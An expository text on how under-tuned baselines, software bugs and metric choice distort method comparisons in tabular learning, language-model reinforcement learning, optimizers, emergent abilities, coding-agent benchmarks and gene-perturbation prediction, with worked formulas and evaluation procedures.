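Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, retuned two of the methods, XGBoost (a widely used boosted-tree program) and a plain neural network, on the 36 datasets. Each got 100 trials, first with hold-out validation and then with five-fold cross-validation. They added the new scores to the original results for 18 methods and ranked all the results on each dataset, with 1 as the best. The table also gives log loss, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

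| Tuning | Neural network: average rank (log loss) | XGBoost: average rank (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, up to 30 trials, hold-out | 10.79 (0.96) | 5.56 (0.39) |
| 100 trials, hold-out | 6.09 (0.40) | 4.13 (0.36) |
| 100 trials, five-fold cross-validation | 2.10 (0.34) | 1.77 (0.34) |

The plain network went from the lower half of the list to a better average rank than any of the original results. XGBoost gained less because its original tuning had harmed it less. It still ranked slightly higher than the network, but the large gap in log loss was gone.

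The validation strategy alone could reverse a result. On the small dataset heart-h, with 100 trials and hold-out validation, XGBoost had a log loss of 0.449 and the network 0.523. With cross-validation, XGBoost had 0.416 and the network 0.376.

These figures don't show that the plain network is the second-best method for tables, because the other methods in the list kept their old, restricted tuning. Part of the gain from cross-validation also came from averaging the predictions of the five models trained on the different folds, which tends to improve accuracy whatever the settings. On the four datasets that took longest to train on, Tschalzev and colleagues had to limit tuning to 20 trials without cross-validation.

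McElfresh and colleagues had also correlated properties of the datasets with the performance gap between the best neural network and the best tree method. Tschalzev and colleagues repeated this analysis on the 36 datasets. With the original scores, the correlation was 0.73 for the number of examples per input column and −0.90 for a measure of how closely single inputs track the answer. With the better-tuned methods and cross-validation, they were −0.02 and −0.16. Weak patterns might still exist, since 36 datasets are few and the rerun did not cover the other 160. But anyone who used the original findings to choose between a network and trees would have been relying largely on differences in tuning.

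McElfresh and colleagues published all their scores, so others could copy them instead of running the baselines. Tschalzev and colleagues name five later papers that compared a new method only with these precomputed scores. A plain network with more tuning trials and cross-validation would also have beaten them, so beating them doesn't show that the new method itself is better.

Tschalzev and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't tune every competing method run at least one strong baseline themselves. They suggest LightGBM, a fast boosted-tree program, tuned with 100 trials, five-fold cross-validation, no time limit and a search range taken from an established automatic tuning tool.

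### The dispute over reinforcement learning for language models

In some comparisons, the baseline is the model that the new method starts from. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, for example, an existing language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Researchers then report how much the model's accuracy rose.

The starting model needs no further training, but its score still depends on the layout of the prompt, the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), the maximum length of an answer and the program that extracts the final result. Leech and colleagues call neglecting such choices for a baseline "runtime nerfing".

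In a 2025 blog post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven much-discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They argued that most had scored the starting model well below its known level. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly.

Chandak and colleagues first examined *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025). It reported that training the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by about 29 points. The paper put the model's score before training at 49%. Chandak and colleagues compared this with the 64.3% found in a re-evaluation, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues,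 2025).

One reader objected that a better test setup might raise the model's scores both before and after training. If it added 15 points to each, the gain from random rewards would remain 21 points. If it raised only the starting score, the gain would shrink to about 6 points (70.4 − 64.3). Nobody could tell from the published numbers which was right. The same reader thought the starting score of 49% was plausible, because the model's developers had reported 55.4%.

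Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% referred to the full MATH dataset, not to the 500 problems. They agreed that testing every model under one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the seven teams had not released their trained models. They maintained the narrower claim that if changes to the test settings can raise accuracy by themselves, a rise after training doesn't show better reasoning. By that argument, the evidence in the seven papers is insufficient, though the methods may still work.

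Later evidence suggests that a better setup does not change all scores equally. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official prompt layout sharply lowered the accuracy of the Qwen starting models, and concludes that their initial accuracy was probably underestimated. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested trained models with matched settings and compared the results with 14 published scores. Eight published scores were higher than the new ones, by up to 15.8 points, and six were lower, by up to 6.4. Some of these differences arise because the original papers measured accuracy in different ways, but adjusting every score by the same amount would still not correct the old comparisons.

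The "Sober Look" re-evaluation addressed the objection by testing models before and after training in one setup. It is not an independent check of the blog post, because Prabhu worked on both. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the temperature and a related sampling setting separately for each model. They also averaged over several runs, since scores on a 30-problem contest can vary widely between runs.

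The benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the starting model. Three reinforcement-learning methods gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a real gain on MATH-500, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but the developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. For a smaller model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, most reinforcement-learning variants brought no significant improvement. One of these, Open-RS3, had a published score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest. In the common setup it scored 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. DeepScaleR was an exception and kept a clear gain, at 37.0%.

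Tu and colleagues likewise conclude that reinforcement learning works for tasks with checkable answers, but that reports often overstate the gains. They add that a fair comparison must give the starting model as many attempts at each problem as the trained model.

It is still unclear why random rewards improved scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and that two other model families improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems in training. Memorization is one of three competing explanations, and better testing of the starting model can't distinguish between them.

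### When faulty code weakens the baseline

A bug can also make a baseline underperform, even when its settings are sensible. Developers usually train a language model to reason by first using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and then reinforcement learning. Several newer methods mix these two stages, and their developers reported better results than with the usual approach.

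Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to two bugs in widely used training software. To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into smaller parts and adds up the corrections computed from each part. In a common memory-saving configuration, the first bug discarded the corrections from every part except the first. The second bug gave every part equal weight, even when one contained far more text than another.

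Supervised fine-tuning averaged 48.3 points over six benchmarks with both bugs, 53.4 with the first fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. The last figure is close to the 53.8 that Limozin and colleagues got from a separate program. The mixed methods ran on that separate program, so the larger bug lowered only the baseline's score.

Under-tuning also contributed. The paper on SRFT, the strongest of the mixed methods on maths, trained its fine-tuning baseline with a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. With the other papers' settings, the baseline rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and SRFT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The paper on another method, Prefix-RFT, copied its baseline scores from an earlier paper affected by the bugs, so the error spread, as it had with TabZilla.

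After the corrections, the full two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with a published average of 53.2 for the best mixed method. With a Llama model, the averages were 43.7 and 21.5. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the mixed methods, and both scored below their published results (46.3 against 50.1 in one case). Comparing against the published scores is therefore safer, and the two-stage recipe scores higher in that comparison too. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, however, SRFT still scored higher, at 62.5 to 59.9. Mixed training might also help after proper fine-tuning, which none of the papers had tried.

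### Optimizers and a tuned AdamW

Even slight under-tuning can seriously distort claims about training speed. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's internal values during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and papers on alternatives have typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. On a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as had been claimed for most of the alternatives.

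Using identical settings for every optimizer would not have been fair either. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Fixing it at 0.1 for both would have tuned it for AdamW but not for Lion.

Wen and colleagues instead applied one search rule to all eleven optimizers. Starting from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one setting at a time over a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the validation error by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. They measured each alternative's speed by how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same error. Against the tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. The order of two optimizers could also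 change late in training, so a comparison halfway through could rank them wrongly.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, explain why speed claims are so sensitive. A language model's error $L$ falls slowly with the amount of computation $C$, roughly as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$. For small changes this gives

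$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

With $\alpha$ as low as 0.05, a 2% difference in error corresponds to a 40% difference in computation, so a slightly mistuned baseline can look very slow.

Qiu and colleagues also dispute that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters and used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Three of the newer optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustment, their advantage faded quickly, which shows that poor tuning can hide a new method's advantage as well as exaggerate it.

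Wen and colleagues also predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they checked the prediction with a full search at that size only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues' explanation could therefore be right, but the two studies also differ in batch size and in training data per parameter. In both studies, the advantage over a tuned AdamW is well below the twofold speedup that many papers had claimed.

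### A procedure for equal terms

For the hospital comparison, these cases suggest the following steps:

1. **Fix the budget and the validation rule before looking at any test score.** This could be 100 trials per method and five-fold cross-validation, with the same folds for every method. If the slowest method can't complete 100 trials, lower the number for all of them.
2. **Tune every method by the same rule.** Take each search range from the method's own paper or from an established tuning tool. If a method's best value lies at the edge of its range, widen the range, whichever method it is. Extra steps such as averaging the five fold models must apply to all methods or to none. If full-size runs are too expensive to tune, tune at a smaller size and check the predicted settings at full size for the rivals and the new method alike.
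3. **Reproduce published numbers.** Do this for every baseline before the final comparison, and find the cause of any shortfall larger than the usual variation between runs. Where no published score exists, a second implementation can serve as the check, as it did for the fine-tuning bugs.
4. **Ask the rivals' authors to review the setup.** Send them the code, search ranges and validation scores before the final test. They want their own method to do well, so they will look for mistakes that the researcher has little reason to look for. McGreivy and Hakim corrected parts of their review after hearing from the papers' authors. Judge any setting that the authors propose on the validation data, and offer the same chance to everyone.
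5. **Report what each method received.** List the trials, computing time, search ranges and chosen settings, and mark any score copied from another paper. If a rival's authors did not reply or still disagree with the setup, say so next to the result.

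## Choosing how to score the methods

The ranking of two methods can change with the metric, even when both use the same data and tuning budget. Each metric measures only one aspect of a model's output, and a method may do well on one aspect and badly on another. *LxCIM* (2025), which proposes a new metric for yes-or-no problems, groups the existing ones by whether they evaluate a model's decisions, its ranking of cases, or its probabilities.

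### Six common metrics

In a yes-or-no problem, a model usually gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and cases above a chosen threshold count as positive. Comparing these decisions with the true answers gives four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), which are positive cases that the model missed. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model catches, TP/(TP + FN). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears, TN/(TN + FP). Precision is the share of its positive decisions that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Three common metrics summarize the decisions:

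$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a method ranks positive cases above negative ones. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting half. A random order gives about 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

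Log loss and squared error test the probabilities themselves. For $n$ cases with true labels $y_i$ (1 or 0) and predicted probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Squared error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both metrics. Squared error on probabilities is also called the Brier score. Statisticians call both metrics proper scoring rules, because a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Squared error also works for numerical outcomes such as days in hospital. For these, researchers often report its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the outcome.

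| Metric | Tests | Rewards | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decisions | Every right decision equally | Which kind of mistake the model makes |
| Balanced accuracy | Decisions | Doing well on both classes | How rare each class is |
| F1 | Decisions | Catching positives with few false alarms | True negatives |
| AUC | Ordering | Scoring positives above negatives | The threshold and the size of the scores |
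| Log loss | Probabilities | Accurate probabilities, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes | Whether an error would change any decision |
| Squared error | Probabilities or numerical predictions | Avoiding large errors | Whether predictions are too high or too low |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses small constructed examples to show how much the items in the last column can matter. In one, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that labels every case negative has an accuracy of 99.0%. A screening model that catches 80 of the positives has an accuracy of only 94.9%, because it also raises 495 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is higher for the screening model (0.875 versus 0.500), but it doesn't show that only 14% of the model's alarms are real.

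True negatives do not affect F1. With 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, F1 is 0.90 whether the model correctly rejects no negative cases or 10,000. F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. In one example, swapping the positive and negative labels raised F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 for the same decisions.

AUC can stay high when positives are rare and most positive predictions are wrong. In another example, AUC was 0.866 both when half the cases were positive and when 1% were, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are reliable. Three versions of one model had the same AUC and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but their log losses were 0.477, 0.519 and 0.547 because two of them gave probabilities that were too cautious or too extreme.

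The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of models that predict numbers. Suppose one model is wrong by 2 days for each of 100 patients, while another is wrong by half a day for 95 patients and by 30 days for the other five. The second model has a slightly lower average error (1.975 versus 2.000 days) but a much higher RMSE (6.7 versus 2.0 days).

### Five cases, two winners

Five cases are enough to make the three groups of metrics disagree. Two models give these probabilities:

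| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Their scores are:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | B |
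| AUC | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.48 | 1.00 | A |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.21 | A |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

At a threshold of 0.5, model A predicts "no" for every case and misses both positives, while B identifies one. AUC is based on the six pairs of one positive and one negative case. A orders all six correctly, but B orders only the three involving case 1 correctly because it gives case 2 its lowest score. Case 2 also contributes 4.61 of B's total log loss of 5.00 before averaging. If B had given that case 0.15 instead of 0.01, its average log loss would be 0.46, lower than A's, but it still would not beat A on AUC.

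Model A's low accuracy is entirely due to the threshold. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.40 gives it perfect accuracy, while B reaches at most 0.8 at any threshold. The researcher should therefore tune the threshold for each method on validation data, like any other setting, since picking 0.35 after seeing these five answers would overstate A's accuracy.

The right threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If the true probability is $p$, answering "yes" costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average and answering "no" costs $p\,c_{FN}$. "Yes" is cheaper when

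$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A threshold of 0.35 suits a user for whom a miss is about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Baygin and colleagues give an example in which a miss is 20 times as bad. Of five ways to choose the threshold, maximizing F1 led to the highest misclassification cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, and requiring a sensitivity of at least 95% on validation data led to the lowest, 274.

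### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$. Per-step success rates of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 then give expected scores of 35%, 60% and 90%, so improving from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25 percentage points. Improving from 0.5 to 0.6 is twice as large a change per step but hard to detect, because it raises the expected score only from 0.1% to 0.6%. On a test of 100 problems, even the better of those two models would more likely than not score zero.

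All-or-nothing scoring can also reverse a ranking if errors cluster. Suppose one model gets 92% of steps right and its errors are independent, so it completes 43% of ten-step problems. Another gets every step right on 80% of the problems and half the steps right on the rest. The second model gets fewer steps right overall, 90%, but completes more problems. Which model is better depends on whether a partly right answer has any value. A partly right bank transfer has none, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for that task.

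### The argument over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric by itself could produce sudden jumps in accuracy as models get larger. A language model writes its answer in small units called tokens, such as the digits of a sum. The accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens is roughly the success rate per token to the power $L$, so it can appear to jump even when the success rate per token rises smoothly with model size.

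"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scored by accuracy, the ability to solve longer problems seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. Rescoring the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, showed smooth improvement instead. Testing on more questions also showed that even the small models had above-chance accuracy.

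In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave a point only if the right option had the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those metrics. A more direct test looked at tasks where a family of models called LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, and the jumps disappeared under squared error. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the claimed emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

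Several replies used continuous metrics and still found abrupt changes:

- Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the turning point remained when they scored the probability of the right answer. Squared error did start to fall earlier, but until then it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.
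- Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of different random starting values. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained under a continuous error measure. The probability of success rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size can therefore see a jump simply because one run landed in the failing group and the next in the successful one.
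- Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped, at the same time as the model learned which earlier tokens to use. Copying those learned patterns into an earlier version of the model recovered most of the ability. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple ones such as repeating a sequence.

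*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the 2023 analysis. It lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where it finds discontinuities even after a change of metric. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the range of scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 8.5, far below the cutoff, which the survey takes to be about 100, even though the rise from 20% to 90% is plainly a jump.

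These replies do not all defend the original claim. Du and colleagues found a gradual climb after a turning point, which supports the idea that an ability can be hard to predict, but not the idea that it appears all at once. Baherwani and colleagues saw real jumps, but mainly during the training of a single model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others.

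A continuous metric doesn't guarantee predictable results either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the log probability of the right answer closely tracked the computation used in training. When they calculated the probability relative to the other options, this was true of only 40%. Squared error did not restore the link, because it also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options.

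Researchers comparing methods should rescore the same outputs with a metric that gives partial credit, and repeat the training runs before calling a difference a leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds across different test subsets and prompts.

### Rescoring the coding agents

The same problem affects current benchmarks for coding agents. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines three benchmarks in which agents must make existing programs faster. Its analysis of rankings covers two, GSO and SWE-fficiency, because the third had no comparable public results from agents. Both benchmarks compare the agent's change with a reference change that developers made to the same program.

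GSO, with 102 tasks, counts a task as solved if the agent's program works and is at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency, with 498 tasks, gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speedup on each task by the reference speedup to get a ratio $r_i$, and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

A single bad result can greatly lower a harmonic mean. Suppose one agent matches the reference on 497 of 498 tasks and has a ratio of 0.001 on the last. Its score is 498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33. A second agent that achieves half the reference speedup on every task scores 0.50 and ranks higher. Under GSO's rule, the first agent would solve 99.8% of the tasks and the second none.

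Eight agents appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which gives 28 pairs to compare. The official rankings order 9 of them differently. One agent built on GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to both benchmarks, the number of reversed pairs fell to 6, and when they applied the harmonic rule to both, it rose to 11. The scoring rule clearly contributes to the reversals, but it is not the only cause of those 11, because the benchmarks also contain different tasks.

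Chen and colleagues isolated the rule's effect by keeping SWE-fficiency's tasks and outputs fixed and raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which limited how much any one task could lower an agent's score. This change reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs of agents and changed the rank of six agents. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, although a single task had accounted for a third of the sum in its official score. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first. It beat the reference on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for the Opus 4.5 agent.

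A minimum of 0.5 isn't necessarily better than a minimum of 0.001. A company that can't tolerate a single disastrous slowdown may prefer the official rule, but a company that tests every change and discards the bad ones may not.

### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 40% is poor on yes-or-no questions but better than guessing on questions with four options. Chance-corrected scores put results on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

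$$\text{Corrected score} = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

With four options, correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 40% into (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. Applying the same correction to every method can't change their order on one dataset. The correction matters mainly for comparing or averaging scores from different datasets, which a later section covers.

Cohen's kappa uses the same formula but estimates chance separately for each model, from how often the model answers "yes" and how often "yes" is the correct answer, so it can change how models rank. In the screening example above, the always-"no" rule has an accuracy of 99% and a chance level of 99%, so its kappa is 0. The screening model has a lower accuracy but a kappa of 0.22. A drawback is that kappa also depends on class balance. Baygin and colleagues show two sets of decisions with the same 85% accuracy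 but kappas of 0.70 and 0.32, with the lower kappa where the classes are more unequal.

Informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for any rule that ignores the inputs. It ranks models in the same order as balanced accuracy. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the decisions and the true labels. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix and, unlike F1, doesn't depend on which class is called positive. But it depends on how common positives are. At a fixed sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, MCC falls from 0.70 when half the cases are positive to 0.07 when one in a thousand is.

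### How often papers rely on one metric

Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, examined results from 3,867 papers in the online database Papers with Code. The database listed only one metric for 77.2% of the 2,298 benchmark datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, appearing for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric listed for 83.1% of those. VentureBeat reported that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) appeared in none of the papers.

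These figures may overstate the problem. People who add results to such a database may enter only a paper's main score. Accuracy can also be a reasonable choice when the classes are about equal in size and all mistakes are equally serious. The study counted how often papers used each metric but not how often the metric was unsuitable.

A newer count suggests that habits have changed little. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to help review papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was more common. Under 15% of papers used squared error and under 5% used log loss, although medical decisions often depend on the size of a risk.

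### Choosing the primary metric before the results

If two methods are equally good and are compared on six independent metrics, the researcher's favoured method wins on at least one of them 98% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that figure, but choosing the metric after seeing the results still gives the favoured method an unfair advantage. The researcher should therefore choose one primary metric in advance, based on how people will use the predictions.

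The hospital claim in the first section uses the error rate. Suppose the hospital phones the patients the model flags, and a missed return costs four times as much as an unnecessary call. Of 1,000 patients, 120 return. Flagging nobody gives an error rate of 12% and costs as much as 120 × 4 = 480 unnecessary calls. A model that catches 80 of the returns and makes 200 unnecessary calls has twice the error rate, 24%, but costs only as much as 40 × 4 + 200 = 360 unnecessary calls. If the hospital chose by error rate, it would reject this model even though using it costs less than flagging nobody.

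A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the decision that depends on the prediction, and ask the people who make it what each kind of mistake costs.
2. Choose the metric that matches this use. The table below adapts the recommendations of Baygin and colleagues.
3. Fix the details that can change the score: which class is positive, how to choose the threshold, how to combine several classes and how much one very bad result can count. On one three-class problem, F1 was 0.890 when the researchers pooled all cases and 0.707 when they gave each class equal weight.
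4. Try the metric on invented predictions, including a constant guess and a few cases where the user knows which model is preferable. If the metric ranks them wrongly, change it now.
5. Write down the primary metric and a few secondary ones before looking at any test scores. Tune every method for the primary metric, including its threshold if it has one.

| Intended use | Primary metric | Report alongside |
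|---|---|---|
| Screening, where a miss is costly | Sensitivity at a threshold fixed in advance | Specificity, precision and total cost |
| Confirming cases, where false alarms are costly | Precision, at the share of positives expected in use | Sensitivity |
| Finding rare positives near the top of a list | Average precision | Precision among the top few |
| Ordering cases with no fixed threshold | AUC | The ROC curve |
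| Telling people their risk | Log loss or squared error | Whether predicted risks match observed rates |
| Predicting a number, where large errors are costly | RMSE | Average absolute error |

If a secondary metric reverses the result, the paper should report the reversal and limit its claim to the primary metric. If the paper also publishes each model's predictions as well as its scores, readers who weigh errors differently can recalculate the ranking without retraining the models.

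## A dispute over baselines and metrics in gene-perturbation prediction

A baseline that is hard to beat under one metric can perform very badly under another, so two teams can test similar methods on the same data and disagree about whether the field has progressed. This has happened in research on gene perturbations, where biologists have argued since 2024 about whether deep learning does better than very simple predictions.

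### The prediction task

A gene is active when the cell makes RNA copies of it. Sequencing machines can count these copies in a single cell to produce an expression profile, which has one number for each of several thousand genes. Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, which they call a perturbation. They then compare the profiles of the perturbed cells with those of unperturbed control cells.

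Testing every gene is expensive, and testing every pair is infeasible because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. Prediction methods learn from perturbations that a lab has tested and predict the average profile after an untested perturbation. Drug developers hope to use the predictions to choose which genes to target.

### Seven deep-learning methods against four baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning methods. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, which are networks pretrained on data from large numbers of cells before being adapted to a particular task. The other two were GEARS, which uses a public catalogue of gene functions, and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict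 perturbation effects, so the team added a linear step that turns their output into gene activity.

Each of the four baselines can be written in one line. Let $y^{\varnothing}$ be the average profile of the control cells and $y^A$ the average profile after gene A is perturbed, both on a logarithmic scale.

| Baseline | Prediction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $y^{\varnothing}$ | The perturbation does nothing |
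| Additive (pairs only) | $y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$ | The effects of two genes add up |
| Mean | $b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y^i$ over the $N$ training perturbations | Every perturbation has the same effect |
| Linear | $GWP^{T} + b$ | Genes that behave alike have similar effects |

If perturbing A alone raises a gene's activity from 2.0 to 2.5 and perturbing B alone lowers it to 1.8, the additive baseline predicts 2.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 2.3 for the pair. The linear baseline describes each measured gene with ten numbers (a row of $G$) and each perturbation with another ten (a row of $P$). Both sets summarize patterns in the training data. The matrix $W$ links the two sets and is fitted by least squares with a small penalty on large entries.

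The first test concerned pairs. The data covered 100 single perturbations and 124 pairs in K562, a human cancer cell line. Each method trained on all the single perturbations and half the pairs and then predicted the other 62 pairs, over five random splits. The main error measure was the distance between the predicted and observed profiles over the 1,000 genes that are most active in control cells:

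$$L_2(\hat y, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{g}(\hat y_g - y_g)^2}$$

All seven methods had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used none of the data on pairs.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are cases where the effect of perturbing a pair of genes differs from the sum of the two single effects. The team found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the deep-learning methods detected them better than the "no change" baseline did. That baseline can detect some interactions because its predictions differ most from the additive ones where the single effects are large, and they differ in the right direction when two large effects partly cancel or overlap.

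The second test was to predict the effects of single-gene perturbations absent from the training data, in three datasets from K562 and a second cell line, RPE1. The team left out CPA, which was not designed for this task, and scFoundation, which needed genes that most of the data lacked. None of the remaining deep methods consistently beat the mean or the linear baseline. One variant of the linear baseline beat everything else, but it took its description of each perturbation from a separate perturbation dataset, which gave it information that the deep methods didn't have.

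The team also tried other metrics on the pairs, including the Pearson delta correlation and errors over different sets of genes, with the same overall result. They asked the developers of all the methods to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the team reported the original version. They used default settings as far as possible and limited fine-tuning to three days, so longer tuning might have helped some methods.

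Weak baselines may explain why the developers' own papers reported more favorable results. The linear model in scGPT's paper, for example, appears to have predicted "no change" for every unseen perturbation.

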